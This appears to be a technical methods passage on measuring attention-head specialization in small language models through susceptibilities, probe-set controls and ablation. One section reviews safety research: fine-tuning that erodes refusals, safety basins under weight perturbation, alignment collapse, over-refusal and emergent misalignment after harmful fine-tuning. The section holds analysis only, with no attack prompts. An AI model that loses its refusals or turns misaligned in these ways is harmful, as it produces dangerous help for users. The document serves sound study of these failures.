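Adjusting for frequency gives a rough check on whether spaces explain head 0:1's outlying response to code. In the CodeParrot sample, heads 0:0 and 0:1 differ by 0.56 on average: 0.40 on spaces, which are 26% of the tokens, and 0.62 on the rest. Court opinions have only about 20% spaces. Giving the code sample that share, with the other tokens scaled up to fill the gap, changes the difference between the heads to

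$$0.20\times0.40+0.80\times0.62\approx0.58.$$

The gap grows slightly when other code tokens replace the extra spaces, because the two heads differ less on spaces than on the rest of the code. The frequency of spaces therefore explains none of the gap. The previous section's estimate that extra spaces explained 5% of it was made by removing the spaces without replacing them.

The decomposition does not apply to the data-refined LLC because the probe data also guide the sampler. Changing a pattern's frequency therefore changes the perturbations as well as the average. In the earlier example of a weight used only for repeated punctuation, making the pattern four times as frequent less than doubled the estimate. An investigator has to equalize the frequencies in the probe texts themselves and then rerun the sampler.

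### Why magnitudes do not compare across probe sets

A susceptibility is a rate of change, so its size depends on the unit used to measure the shift. If a probe set is half code and half ordinary training text, every head's susceptibility is half what it would be for pure code. Baker and colleagues express this by replacing the shift $h$ with $h/\kappa$, which multiplies every susceptibility by $\kappa$. The theory gives no reason to treat a full step towards code as equal in size to a full step towards court opinions.

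The susceptibility to data identical to the training data is zero by definition, and this also affects sources that belong to the training mixture. If a source $d$ makes up a share $p$ of the mixture, the training loss already contains $p$ times the loss on that source, and

$$\Delta L=L_d-L=(1-p)\,\big(L_d-L_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The response is therefore $1-p$ times the contrast between the source and everything else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the heads responded weakly to the general web crawl because it makes up about 18% of the Pile, but that share would reduce the response by only about 18%. Most of the weakness must come from the crawl's resemblance to the rest of the mixture, unless filtering the training data left the crawl with a far larger share.

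If a set of sources makes up the whole training distribution, their susceptibilities, weighted by share, must add up to zero. A head with a negative response to code must have a positive response to at least one other source. The weighted sum is therefore a useful check on the estimates. A head's response to code is also relative to the rest of the training data, so changing only the mixture could change its value.

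Comparing heads on one probe set avoids the problem of units. To compare probe sets, one can divide each set's responses by their overall size and compare only the profiles across heads. One can also use the correlation between the observable and $\Delta L$ over the draws, which does not change when the shift is rescaled. However, noise in the measured losses pulls this correlation towards zero, so a small probe set can look less relevant than it is.

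### Probe sets far from the training data

A data-refined LLC needs the gradient check described earlier when the probe is far from the training data, because $w^*$ may not be near a minimum of the probe loss. With training-guided sampling, the main risk is that the linear prediction fails for a shift of realistic size. To test this, one can sample from the posterior for the mixed data at two or three mixing shares and compare the change in the observable with the prediction. Lowering the share in the estimator from 10% to 5% does not test it, because that only halves the expected answer.

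A probe set's subject label is a poor guide to its distance from a model's training data. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures language models' loss on 546 kinds of English text and code. They trained six models with a billion weights each, every one on a different corpus, and controlled the other conditions. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, had anomalously high loss on some domains, and their loss on some did not improve consistently with more training. The same probe set can therefore be close to one model's training data and far from another's, so the check is necessary for each model.

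Comparing models raises a related problem, because the reference distribution can change along with the model. *Patterning* reports the average response to each pattern in seven models, some of them trained on altered data. In one, the fin of space tokens described in the previous section was stunted. This model's responses on the original training distribution differed most from the original model's on spacing tokens, as one would hope. Another model, with an enlarged fin of closing delimiters, was measured on its own training distribution, which had extra closing braces. Comparing those values with the original model's would mix a change in the model with a change in the data.

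### Differences in baseline loss

How hard a text is to predict can by itself change how much the loss rises when the weights move. If a model predicts between two options and gives probability $p$ to the one that occurs, the curvature of the loss with respect to that option's score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$, so a small random disturbance to the score raises the loss about 25 times as much on the undecided prediction. Large disturbances can have the reverse effect, because an undecided prediction has less accuracy to lose.

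A sign of this bias is that, for nearly every head, ranking the probe sets by response gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The remedy is to record each token's loss at $w^*$, group the tokens into narrow bands of loss, and compare the probe sets within each band. Matching on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are, works better than matching on loss when the observed tokens are a noisy sample of those that could have occurred.

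Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's loss and its susceptibility in head 0:0. This is somewhat reassuring for their model, but the correlation can also be near zero when susceptibilities are large at both ends of the range of losses and small in the middle, so plotting susceptibility against loss is a useful check.

Average loss can also mislead about how similar two datasets are. Magnusson and colleagues measured the same model on two overlapping collections of academic papers and obtained perplexities of 391,171 and 14. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the losses were about 12.9 and 2.6. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model was confidently wrong about some tokens in the first collection. Magnusson and colleagues point to differences in how the collectors processed the texts, which a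 label such as "academic papers" does not describe.

### Tokenizer, layout and context length

The tokenizer determines the units over which the loss is averaged. Wang and colleagues tested only languages in the Latin alphabet because the small model's vocabulary has just 5,000 tokens. A tokenizer of this type represents a character outside its vocabulary as several byte tokens. A Chinese character typically takes three bytes, so a text of 1,024 tokens might hold fewer than 350 characters, and much of the loss would come from predicting the remaining bytes of a character. A head's strong response on such text might therefore reflect its role in predicting bytes and not anything specific to Chinese.

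The same problem exists in a milder form among languages that use the Latin alphabet. A vocabulary built mainly on English breaks words in other languages into more pieces, so pieces from the middle of a word are more frequent. Punctuation matters even in English. Wang and colleagues found that their tokenizer garbled some curly quotation marks, and that heads 0:6 and 1:4 each predict what follows a different variant of the closing mark. Heads 1:1 and 1:2 help predict the double spaces in texts that put two spaces after a full stop. Two sets of news stories could therefore produce different responses in these heads because their publishers used different typography.

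Comparing tokens per byte is a quick test for such a mismatch. Magnusson and colleagues recommend using one vocabulary for all models or, where that is impossible, dividing the loss by the number of bytes, though they say this only partly solves the problem. When testing a single model, it is better to choose probe sets with similar tokens per byte and to convert quotation marks, spaces and line breaks to one style. *Perturbation* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model on a single example and traces which other inputs the change affects, also found that tokenization influenced its results.

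Errors in preparing a dataset leave similar artifacts. Magnusson and colleagues adopted a collection of tweets from an earlier benchmark and had to correct a loading error that turned emoji into strings of byte codes. The collection is meant for comparing African-American and White-aligned English, so without the correction, any difference in emoji use between the groups would have become a difference in strings of letters and digits. Reading a few dozen decoded texts from every probe set catches many problems of this kind.

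Per-token susceptibilities also tend to rise with the length of the preceding text, so probe sets have to match in the positions they cover. Cutting every text to 1,024 tokens is not enough. If short documents are joined to fill the window, a token at position 800 of an email collection may have only 50 relevant tokens before it, whereas the same position in a court opinion may have 799. Collections of short documents also contain more of the markers that separate documents, which Baker and colleagues list among the most negative tokens for several heads on emails, Wikipedia and code. Magnusson and colleagues avoid the issue by evaluating each document separately and splitting only those that exceed the window. An investigator can then compare tokens at the same distance from the start of their document.

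### Repeated and memorized text

Code repositories contain many copies of the same licence notices and standard files. If one notice makes up 5% of the tokens in a probe set and has a response of −4, it contributes −0.2 to the average, as much as all the induction tokens in set A above. The head may have memorized just that notice, and the result would still look like a response to code.

One sign of this problem is that a few texts account for most of the total response. Another is a long run of tokens with near-zero loss. Removing duplicates within the probe set prevents one text from counting many times, but the model may still have memorized the remaining copy. The best test for memorization is to compare texts from the training data with unseen texts from the same source.

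Text that a model did not see in training can be hard to find. According to Magnusson and colleagues, the Pile's creators removed duplicate documents from only 2 of its 22 domains before splitting off the held-out data, so the held-out data may contain training text. Magnusson and colleagues searched for overlap paragraph by paragraph and removed every training document that contained a match. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols because short matches can be coincidences. Someone studying a finished model cannot change its training data but can run the same search and remove the matches from the probe set.

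Magnusson and colleagues gave up on this method for code, because code consists almost entirely of short lines that often recur. One alternative is to search for long runs of identical tokens that span several lines. Another is to use files written after the training data was collected, though programming habits may have changed in the meantime.

### Labels that bundle many patterns

A dataset labelled "code" can contain indentation, brackets, repeated names, English comments and licence notices, and a measured response could come from any of them. Wang and colleagues describe head 1:4 as especially relevant to news, but their examples also include citation formats, web addresses and phrases such as "prevent ... from". The head's value on a news dataset would combine its responses to whichever of these the dataset contains.

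Common strings also count for more in the average. Magnusson and colleagues found that a few vocabulary entries account for most of a model's loss. A property that distinguishes legal reasoning from other writing may affect only a few tokens per page, while commas and spaces dominate the average.

Breaking the average down by pattern shows how much each one contributes, and the investigator can then vary the patterns separately. It is easy to produce code without comments, comments without code, and code with its variable names consistently replaced by neutral ones. If a head's response to code stays when comments are removed but falls when repeated names are made unique, the claim should be about repeated names. Removing comments also brings the remaining code closer together, so the investigator needs to check context length and baseline loss for each edit.

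### Selection among many probe sets

Sixteen heads and 13 datasets give 208 values. If no head specialized in anything and the estimates were independent, about ten of these values would pass a 5% significance test, and the largest would typically lie about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Anyone who searched the whole table for that value and then wrote a paper about its head and dataset would be reporting noise.

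All the datasets share the same draws of the weights, so the estimates are not independent, and a standard correction for 208 tests may be far too strict or may miss errors that affect many values at once. A better approach is to compute per-token susceptibilities for a large sample of the training data, repeatedly divide its texts at random into 13 sets of the right size, and record the largest response in each division. A real result should stand out from these maxima. Repeating the division needs no further runs of the model, but each text must stay whole because its tokens are not independent. This method also misses noise from the sampler, and measuring that noise requires new chains.

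Sample size also matters, because smaller probe sets produce more extreme averages. Magnusson and colleagues measured how the variance of perplexity fell as the sample grew, and chose about 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source. Baker and colleagues' per-token measurements used roughly 164,000 tokens per dataset, but these came from only 160 texts, so the effective sample for a property that varies between documents is closer to 160.

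Choosing probe sets in groups can also bias the result, though less obviously. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most among the sets it receives, so adding five more programming languages to the 13 subsets would make a contrast between code and prose more prominent, even though the model had not changed.

### Controls

Each control below removes a different explanation for a response.

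| Control | What it preserves | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of the training data | All properties, apart from chance | The true susceptibility is zero, so the spread of the estimates shows the noise |
| Shuffled text | The frequency of each token | A response that survives does not depend on word order |
| Matched text from another domain | The properties chosen for matching | A response of the same size means that the domain itself may be irrelevant |
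| Synthetic templates | Everything except one chosen feature | A difference between two versions comes from that feature |

For an LLC, random subsets of the training data should reproduce the ordinary weight-refined value, and not zero.

Shuffling all the tokens in a text destroys its grammar and repetition, but it also produces text unlike anything in training. The loss jumps, and a change in response could come from that unfamiliarity alone. Shuffling in stages is more informative. Shuffling the lines of a program preserves the syntax within each line and most of the repeated names, while shuffling the tokens within each line destroys the syntax but leaves each name near its original position. The stage at which the response changes suggests what the response depends on. Shuffled text is unsuitable for probe-guided sampling, because the sampler could easily find weights that predict it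 better than $w^*$ does.

An investigator who uses matched text as a control has to decide what to match. If the claim is that a head responds to something in code beyond its repeated syntax, the comparison prose should contain as much repetition as the code. But if the claim is that the head responds to code because of its repetition, matching on repetition would remove the effect under study. The investigator therefore has to make step 2 of the procedure explicit for this control to be informative.

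Templates give the most control over a single feature. For example, Wang and colleagues used artificial sentences with simple and nested brackets, and comparing the two kinds was more informative than either result alone. But a template's own wording can affect the results. In the generated mathematics problems that Baker and colleagues used, the extreme positive tokens for heads 0:1 and 0:4 were the endings of words such as "derivative", "Determine" and "replacement". These are stock words of the problem generator, so the responses to them are little evidence about mathematics. Using several differently worded templates, and checking that the result holds for each, reduces this risk.

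*Perturbation* acknowledges that how well its results can be interpreted depends on how well the controls are chosen. The same applies here, because a head that passes four badly chosen controls has been tested only weakly.

### Curated, sampled and model-generated sets

A curated set contains texts that the investigator picked or edited by hand. It offers the best control over the property of interest, and the paired edits in step 3 are an example. Curated sets are usually small, and people tend to pick clear examples, so a loss response measured on one may not extend to ordinary text. Someone who does not know the hypothesis, or at least has not seen the results, should pick the texts.

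A sampled set consists of texts drawn at random from a source, which is identified by information such as a file extension or website. Wang and colleagues, for example, selected abstracts by subject category. A random sample shows how a head responds to typical text from the source, but it also includes everything that distinguishes the source, such as its typography and licence notices. Baker and colleagues took the first 100,000 rows of each subset, which is a random sample only if the rows were already in random order.

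Model-generated sets allow a kind of control that natural text does not. Besides the one-layer model described earlier, Wang and colleagues used a model without attention as the target, which made the early stage of learning common pairs easier to see. Both targets have the drawback that the trained weights stop being near a minimum once the larger model overtakes the smaller one.

Using a large language model to write the probe texts is more convenient but makes the results harder to interpret, because the texts will all share that model's writing patterns. Comparing generated legal text with human-written news, for example, would confound subject matter with authorship. If generated text is necessary, the same model should write both sets from instructions that differ only in the property under study.

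To test a claim about specialization, it makes sense to first use sampled sets to check for an effect in ordinary text, and then use curated pairs to find its cause. Generated sets are most useful when natural text cannot separate two properties.

### Whose categories are they?

Every probe set depends on someone's idea of how text divides into kinds. If a model groups text differently, comparing code with legal text may give a clear result even though that division does not correspond to anything in the model. Matching the sets more carefully does not solve this problem, because the investigator also chooses which properties to match.

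Building probe sets from existing categories helps a little, because other people drew the boundaries for other purposes and the investigator cannot move them after seeing the results. Magnusson and colleagues mostly used existing labels, such as discussion forums, file types and Wikipedia's subject headings. They also warn against assuming that a model that fits a domain better has more of the skills people value in that domain. They look for anomalies in the results to find out what a model is learning, instead of starting from what it ought to learn.

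Gordon and colleagues went further and clustered individual tokens by their responses, without using the dataset labels to form the groups. Wang, Baker and colleagues had sorted tokens into eight patterns, such as numerals and word endings. Many of Gordon and colleagues' clusters subdivide patterns like these in ways that nobody had specified.

The choice of tokens still affects which clusters can form. Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, regardless of the subset's size. The general web crawl therefore supplied about 8% of the tokens, although it makes up 18% of the Pile, and small sources supplied far more than their share. One of the clusters consists of commas in lists of internal email addresses, apparently from the Enron collection. Enron emails make up only about 0.14% of the Pile, so a proportional sample of 780,000 tokens would have contained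 about 1,100 tokens from them. Since the method discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens, a pattern found only in these emails would have needed to cover about one in 55 of their tokens to form a cluster, compared with one in 3,000 under equal sampling.

The method subtracts each component's average over all the sampled tokens, so the composition of the sample also determines the zero point. Including more mathematics would change which responses count as unusual. Gordon and colleagues add that each token in its context is an "impure probe", since several patterns usually contribute to the same continuation. They also note that different clustering settings could produce different boundaries, although they found the results robust to reasonable changes.

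Clustering replaces a choice of categories with a choice of texts, which is an improvement because texts are easier to vary. An investigator can repeat the clustering with proportional sampling, or leave out one source at a time and see which clusters remain. A cluster that disappears when one source is left out may still be real, but it describes only the model's response to that source. Resampling cannot reveal a pattern that is missing from every source, such as film dialogue in this case.

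Token clusters can also serve as the categories in the frequency and response calculation, provided that the clusters are found in one set of texts and their responses are measured in another. If the same tokens are used for both, the responses within a cluster will look more alike than they are, because the tokens were grouped for having similar responses. This can be avoided by dividing the documents in half before any analysis and using one half for each step.

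## Using harmful text and safety data as probes

Loss on harmful text bears only indirectly on safety. It measures how well a model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. A claim that a head specializes in code is about this kind of prediction, but a claim about safety is usually about behaviour, such as whether the model complies when someone asks for dangerous help. A model may predict insults well because its training data included many forum threads, and a good content filter needs the same ability.

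Averaging also hides the tokens that matter most. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens. Models A and B both have an average loss of 1.5 on the last 199, but A gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.0001. Their average losses on the whole answer are 1.50 and 1.54. That gap is easy to overlook, even though A would start such an answer half the time and B almost never. An investigator should therefore report the loss on the first few tokens separately.

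Experiments support this focus on the opening. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an aligned model, one trained to refuse harmful requests, with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At the first token of the answer, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for compliance words grew larger. In models that had lost their refusals, supplying a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights.

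### Four probes and what they can show

"Harmful text" can refer to several kinds of data, and a safety claim usually needs a comparison between two of them:

- toxic web text, such as abusive forum posts;
- harmful answers to requests, in the model's chat format;
- refusals of the same requests;
- harmless text on the same subjects, such as advice on storing chemicals safely or a news report about fraud.

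| Claim about a component | Comparison that bears on it | Likely confound |
|---|---|---|
| It helps to predict toxic language | Toxic web text against harmless web text on the same subjects | A few offensive words |
| It helps to predict harmful instructions in particular | Harmful answers against harmless answers on the same subjects | Length, and the list format of many instructions |
| It helps the model refuse instead of complying | Refusals against harmful answers to the same requests | Stock phrases in refusals |
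| It responds to harm and not to alarming words | Refusal against compliance, for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sound harmful | How well the wording matches |

Without the harmless text, a head that predicts chemical names would look like a head for dangerous chemistry. Refusals need their own control because they are formulaic. A head could respond to "I can't" in any context, so the probe set should include sentences such as "I can't open that file". The last comparison in the table concerns over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign.

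For the choice between refusing and complying, a difference is more informative than either loss alone:

$$m(w)=\log p(\text{refusal opening}\mid x,w)-\log p(\text{compliant opening}\mid x,w),$$

where $x$ is the request. This margin can serve as an observable. Unlike the training loss, it generally has a slope at $w^*$, so its covariance with another loss includes the slope term that classical influence functions measure.

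Refusal and harmfulness also need separate labels. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a rule for detecting refusals with Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful content, on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on 9,653, or about 11%. The paper counts a response as a coherent refusal only if it has a refusal phrase in its first 400 characters and a perplexity below 50 under the original model. The perplexity limit is useful in perturbation experiments because damaged weights can produce garbled text that contains a refusal phrase.

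### Choosing the loss that guides the sampler

Most chat models are further trained on human preferences or by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses, so their weights do not minimize the next-token loss on any collection of text. Safety training has also lowered the probability of harmful answers, so sampling weights using the loss on those answers could easily give a negative estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC). The sampler should use some other loss, which the investigator still has to choose, and the harmful answers should be used only to score the sampled weights.

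Next-token loss on ordinary text takes little compute to measure and can be compared with the loss of the model before tuning. But its gradient is not zero at the tuned weights, so the gradient check is essential.

**A preference loss** matches training on pairs of responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used one for their reward model, with

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $r$ is the score the model gives to the preferred response $y^+$ or the rejected response $y^-$. Only the difference between the scores matters. In a model that writes text, the corresponding loss barely restrains changes that make both responses equally less likely, so the sampler could reach weights that no longer produce coherent sentences. If the model already ranks every pair correctly, the loss can also keep falling as the differences grow, in which case $w^*$ is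 not a minimum.

**Regret**, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, suits reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory of the LLC to this case. The difficulty is that perturbed weights would produce different responses from the recorded ones, so each recorded response needs a correction factor:

$$G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\prod_t\frac{\pi_w(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t-1})}{\pi_{w_i}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t-1})}\right]g_i.$$

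Here $g_i$ is the regret of response $i$, and the fraction compares the probabilities of each action $a$ after observation $o$ under the perturbed weights $w$ and the original weights $w_i$. For a language model, the actions are tokens. If a perturbation makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratios multiply to about 17,000, and a few responses can dominate the average. The paper's experiments used a small gridworld, where this problem is much milder.

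**Divergence from the original model** is often the most practical choice. The investigator samples responses from the trained weights and measures how much less likely the perturbed weights make them:

$$D(w)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,w^*)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,w^*)-\log p(y\mid x,w)\big].$$

This loss is zero at $w^*$ and never negative, so $w^*$ is a minimum by construction. The same is true for any model, however badly trained, so the result shows how tightly the weights fix the model's current behaviour, but not what training optimized.

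### How much direct evidence exists

No published study appears to have estimated a refined LLC, or the susceptibility of a component, with harmful text as the probe.

The most closely related work is the reward-model study by Wang, Donoway and Murfet. Their observables included the loss on pairs where the better response refuses a dangerous request, and on pairs where it answers a request that the model should not refuse. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected these losses, but did not compare parts of the network. A later section covers their retraining results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses classical influence functions to find training text that contributes to toxic output, but does not identify specialized components.

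Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse by imitation, by imitation with written safety reasoning, and by preference optimization. The training method changed how the models computed refusals, so an attention head that matters for refusals after one kind of training may not matter after another. Studying one chat model would therefore not be enough to establish which heads matter for refusals in general.

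### Random noise in aligned models

There is more evidence on how perturbing all the weights changes an aligned model's behaviour. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights in random directions, scaling the change to the size of each layer's weights. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and counted any response without refusal keywords as a successful attack. The models kept refusing after small perturbations, but beyond some distance refusals fell abruptly. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals held a "safety basin".

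The paper's VISAGE score averages 100 minus the attack success rate over perturbations of up to half the weights' norm. Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna 73.26, though the paper elsewhere gives Vicuna's score as 77.37. After fine-tuning on each of three small harmful datasets, Llama 2 had the lower attack success rate on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, but only by 1.3 to 4 percentage points, and both models' rates were at least 85%. Two models and such small gaps are weak evidence that the score predicts risk. Changing only the system prompt moved one Mistral model's score between 20.78 and 86.24, so comparisons between models need to hold the prompt fixed.

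Another problem is that keyword scoring counts garbled output as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal. Peng and colleagues say the perturbed models still wrote fluently when attack success was high, which partly addresses this concern. Keyword scoring can also overcount refusals. An untuned Llama 2 sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal.

For comparison, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, so they concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. Later work contradicts this. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to three models of similar size and found basins for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In their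 Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the general knowledge basin and wider than the coding basin, so safety was not always the most fragile ability.

The shape depends on how the model's answers are scored. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly when they marked generated answers as right or wrong, whereas scores that used the model's probabilities changed smoothly. If the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.999 to 0.9, the token's loss rises about a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.105, but a model that always picks the most likely token still refuses. This change would affect an LLC estimate but not a count of refusals, so a model can have a wide safety basin and still have a high LLC on refusals.

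Random noise can also miss the most damaging directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. But when they searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability they tested. *AsFT* (2025) likewise found that models tolerate much larger changes along the direction of alignment training than along a harmful one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages VISAGE over 100 random directions, while Peng and colleagues used three. This makes the average more precise, but the sample is still very unlikely to include a rare damaging direction.

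Prompts optimized to defeat one particular model make poor probes. Peng and colleagues found that slightly perturbed models resisted such prompts better than the original did. This is probably because the prompts were fitted closely to the original weights, which makes the result weak evidence about the model's safety in general.

### Curvature on safety data

Two 2026 papers replace random noise with the Fisher information matrix, the measure of curvature built from gradients. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates the matrix from 100 safe responses, using a random projection to make it manageable. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the paper's overlap score is $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. A high score means the update moved the weights in directions the safe responses are sensitive to.

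They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. With all of Llama 3.2 3B's weights free to change, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries, random instructions or maths problems | 1.38 to 1.77 |
| Selected instructions, risky financial advice or bad medical advice | 3.65 to 3.82 |
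| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.51 |

The overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others, but not the selected instructions, which raised harmfulness to 3.70. It also did not track harmfulness under LoRA, a common method that trains only a small addition to the weights. The categories fitted Qwen3-1.7B less well, since 100 ordinary maths problems raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

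The score is calculated from the weight change, so it can indicate damage before anyone tests the model's behaviour, but only after fine-tuning. It also grows with the square of the weight change's length, so a high value may only mean that the change was large. Computing the same score from harmless answers would show whether a high value is specific to safety.

Springer and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the decline in safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the model starts exactly optimal on its safety data, which a real chat model can only approximate. They did not measure the curvature term that the result depends on because doing so would take too much compute.

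Guo and colleagues computed the largest Fisher eigenvalue in each block of weights, separately for 100 safety prompts paired with refusals and, as a measure of ordinary capability, 100 science questions paired with correct answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science. Across their experiments, attack success reached 85.7%, while science accuracy fell by about 10%.

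Guo and colleagues' version of the Fisher matrix mixes curvature with how well the model predicts the target, so these figures are weaker evidence of a safety-specific change than they seem. In a choice between two options, the squared gradient for the target's score is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the target's probability. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, this grows a hundredfold, while the curvature, $p(1-p)$, grows only ninefold. Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely would therefore raise the measured "sharpness" even if nothing else changed. The two ratios also come from different models, because the science control used a separately trained model. Measuring both in one model, with refusals and answers matched for loss, would be a better test.

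The same effect may explain why Guo and colleagues found that alignment makes the safety geometry about a hundred times flatter, since an aligned model predicts refusals much better. Springer and colleagues call alignment sharp, but they mean that a few directions dominate the curvature within an aligned model. Guo and colleagues reported that kind of concentration for their baseline model, before alignment. Their flattening result concerns the absolute size of the curvature, so both claims can be true.

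### Comparison with emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Weight-perturbation methods can be tested on how well they predict which prompts a given fine-tuning run will affect, and simpler methods already predict some of this.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that distance in a model's internal representations predicts which prompts draw bad behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on 822 general prompts and measured how far each lay from the average activation on the harmful dataset's prompts. Afterwards, another model rated the fine-tuned model's responses for evil from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to that average drew higher ratings. The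 Spearman correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.067 for the models before harmful fine-tuning.

This result is weaker evidence about individual prompts than it sounds. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer with the best correlation. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts. If the relationship is linear with evenly spread noise, a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts would become −0.73 for groups of 20. Distance is also related to how open-ended a prompt is, at least for three of the four datasets. The near-zero correlation before fine-tuning is only mildly reassuring, because ratings vary little when a model rarely misbehaves.

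In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict later alignment scores on individual questions. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variance in scores on questions held out from the fit. In most cases, a lower loss on the narrow harmful data also went with more misalignment, so the training loss is another baseline that takes little compute.

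A weight-perturbation signal would be useful only if it improved on these predictors. A natural candidate is the covariance used in Bayesian influence functions. It would be computed before fine-tuning, between the loss on a harmful training example and the loss on a harmful answer to an unrelated prompt. A positive covariance would predict that training on the example makes that answer more likely. The test should use individual prompts and datasets held out from fitting, and should measure how much the covariance improves a predictor that already uses distance, open-endedness and prompt activations.

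Changing the format of the training data would make the test harder. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A signal that responds only to harmful subject matter would not reflect that drop. The test should also include LoRA, since Zhang and colleagues used it throughout and the overlap score failed with it.

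Estimating susceptibilities for the reward model with 9 billion weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours, whereas activation distance takes one evaluation of the model per prompt. Predicting the same prompts equally well would not justify the extra compute. Identifying which components spread the bad behaviour might justify it, because distance between prompts cannot identify them.

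## Testing whether a signal shows specialization

If a head scores higher on code than on prose, the difference could support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the loss on code is sensitive to the head, that the head computes something particular to code, or that code caused the head to form.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
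| Sensitivity | An estimate that holds up across chains and sampler settings, and agreement with a second method such as ablation | The gap disappears in new chains |
| Particular computation | A larger effect on code than on prose with matching repetition and punctuation, and an experiment that traces what the head passes on | The head has the same effect on the matched prose |
| Cause | New models trained with more or less code, using several random seeds for each amount | The head forms just as often without code |

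A head can meet the requirements for sensitivity but not the other requirements for specialization. For example, head 0:1 had the most negative susceptibility to code, but it attends to the previous token in any kind of text.

A measurement on finished weights is especially weak evidence of cause, because heads change roles during training. According to Wang and colleagues, heads 0:1 and 0:4 seem to have first predicted short common sequences and only later become previous-token heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, but it had largely stopped doing this by the end of training. The data that first shaped a head may therefore differ from the data on which it matters most at the end.

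### Comparison with ablation

Ablation is a useful check on sensitivity because it changes a head's output and needs no sampler. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares ablation to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists remove a gene to learn what it does. But there are several ways to remove a head, and they measure different things.

A head's output is the sum $\mu+\delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over a reference dataset and $\delta(x)$ is the part that depends on the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$, the value from a different text $x'$. If $\mu$ has length 3 and $\delta$ has an average squared length of 1, the average squared change in the output is 10 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and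 2 for resampling. Most of the damage from zero ablation could therefore come from removing a constant that the later layers were trained to receive.

The investigator also has to decide which of a head's effects on later heads to include. A full ablation removes all of them. The pattern-preserving ablation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* leaves later heads' attention patterns unchanged, so it would hide most of what a previous-token head does for induction, because that head mainly helps the induction head attend to the right place.

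Wang and colleagues tried zero, mean and resampling ablation on all sixteen heads throughout training. At the end of training, resampling ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC. This is good support for the sensitivity claim, because the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors. However, Wang and colleagues don't give a rank correlation, and each head has one ablation score rather than separate scores for code and prose. The comparison therefore supports the general ranking more than the gap between heads 1:6 and 1:7 on code.

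The methods also disagreed in places:

- Ablation set head 0:0 apart for much of training, while the refined LLC placed it near the other layer 0 multigram heads.
- The refined LLC distinguished heads 1:6 and 0:5 more clearly than ablation did.
- Head 1:3 had a peak between the second and third stages of training under zero ablation, but not under the other two versions.

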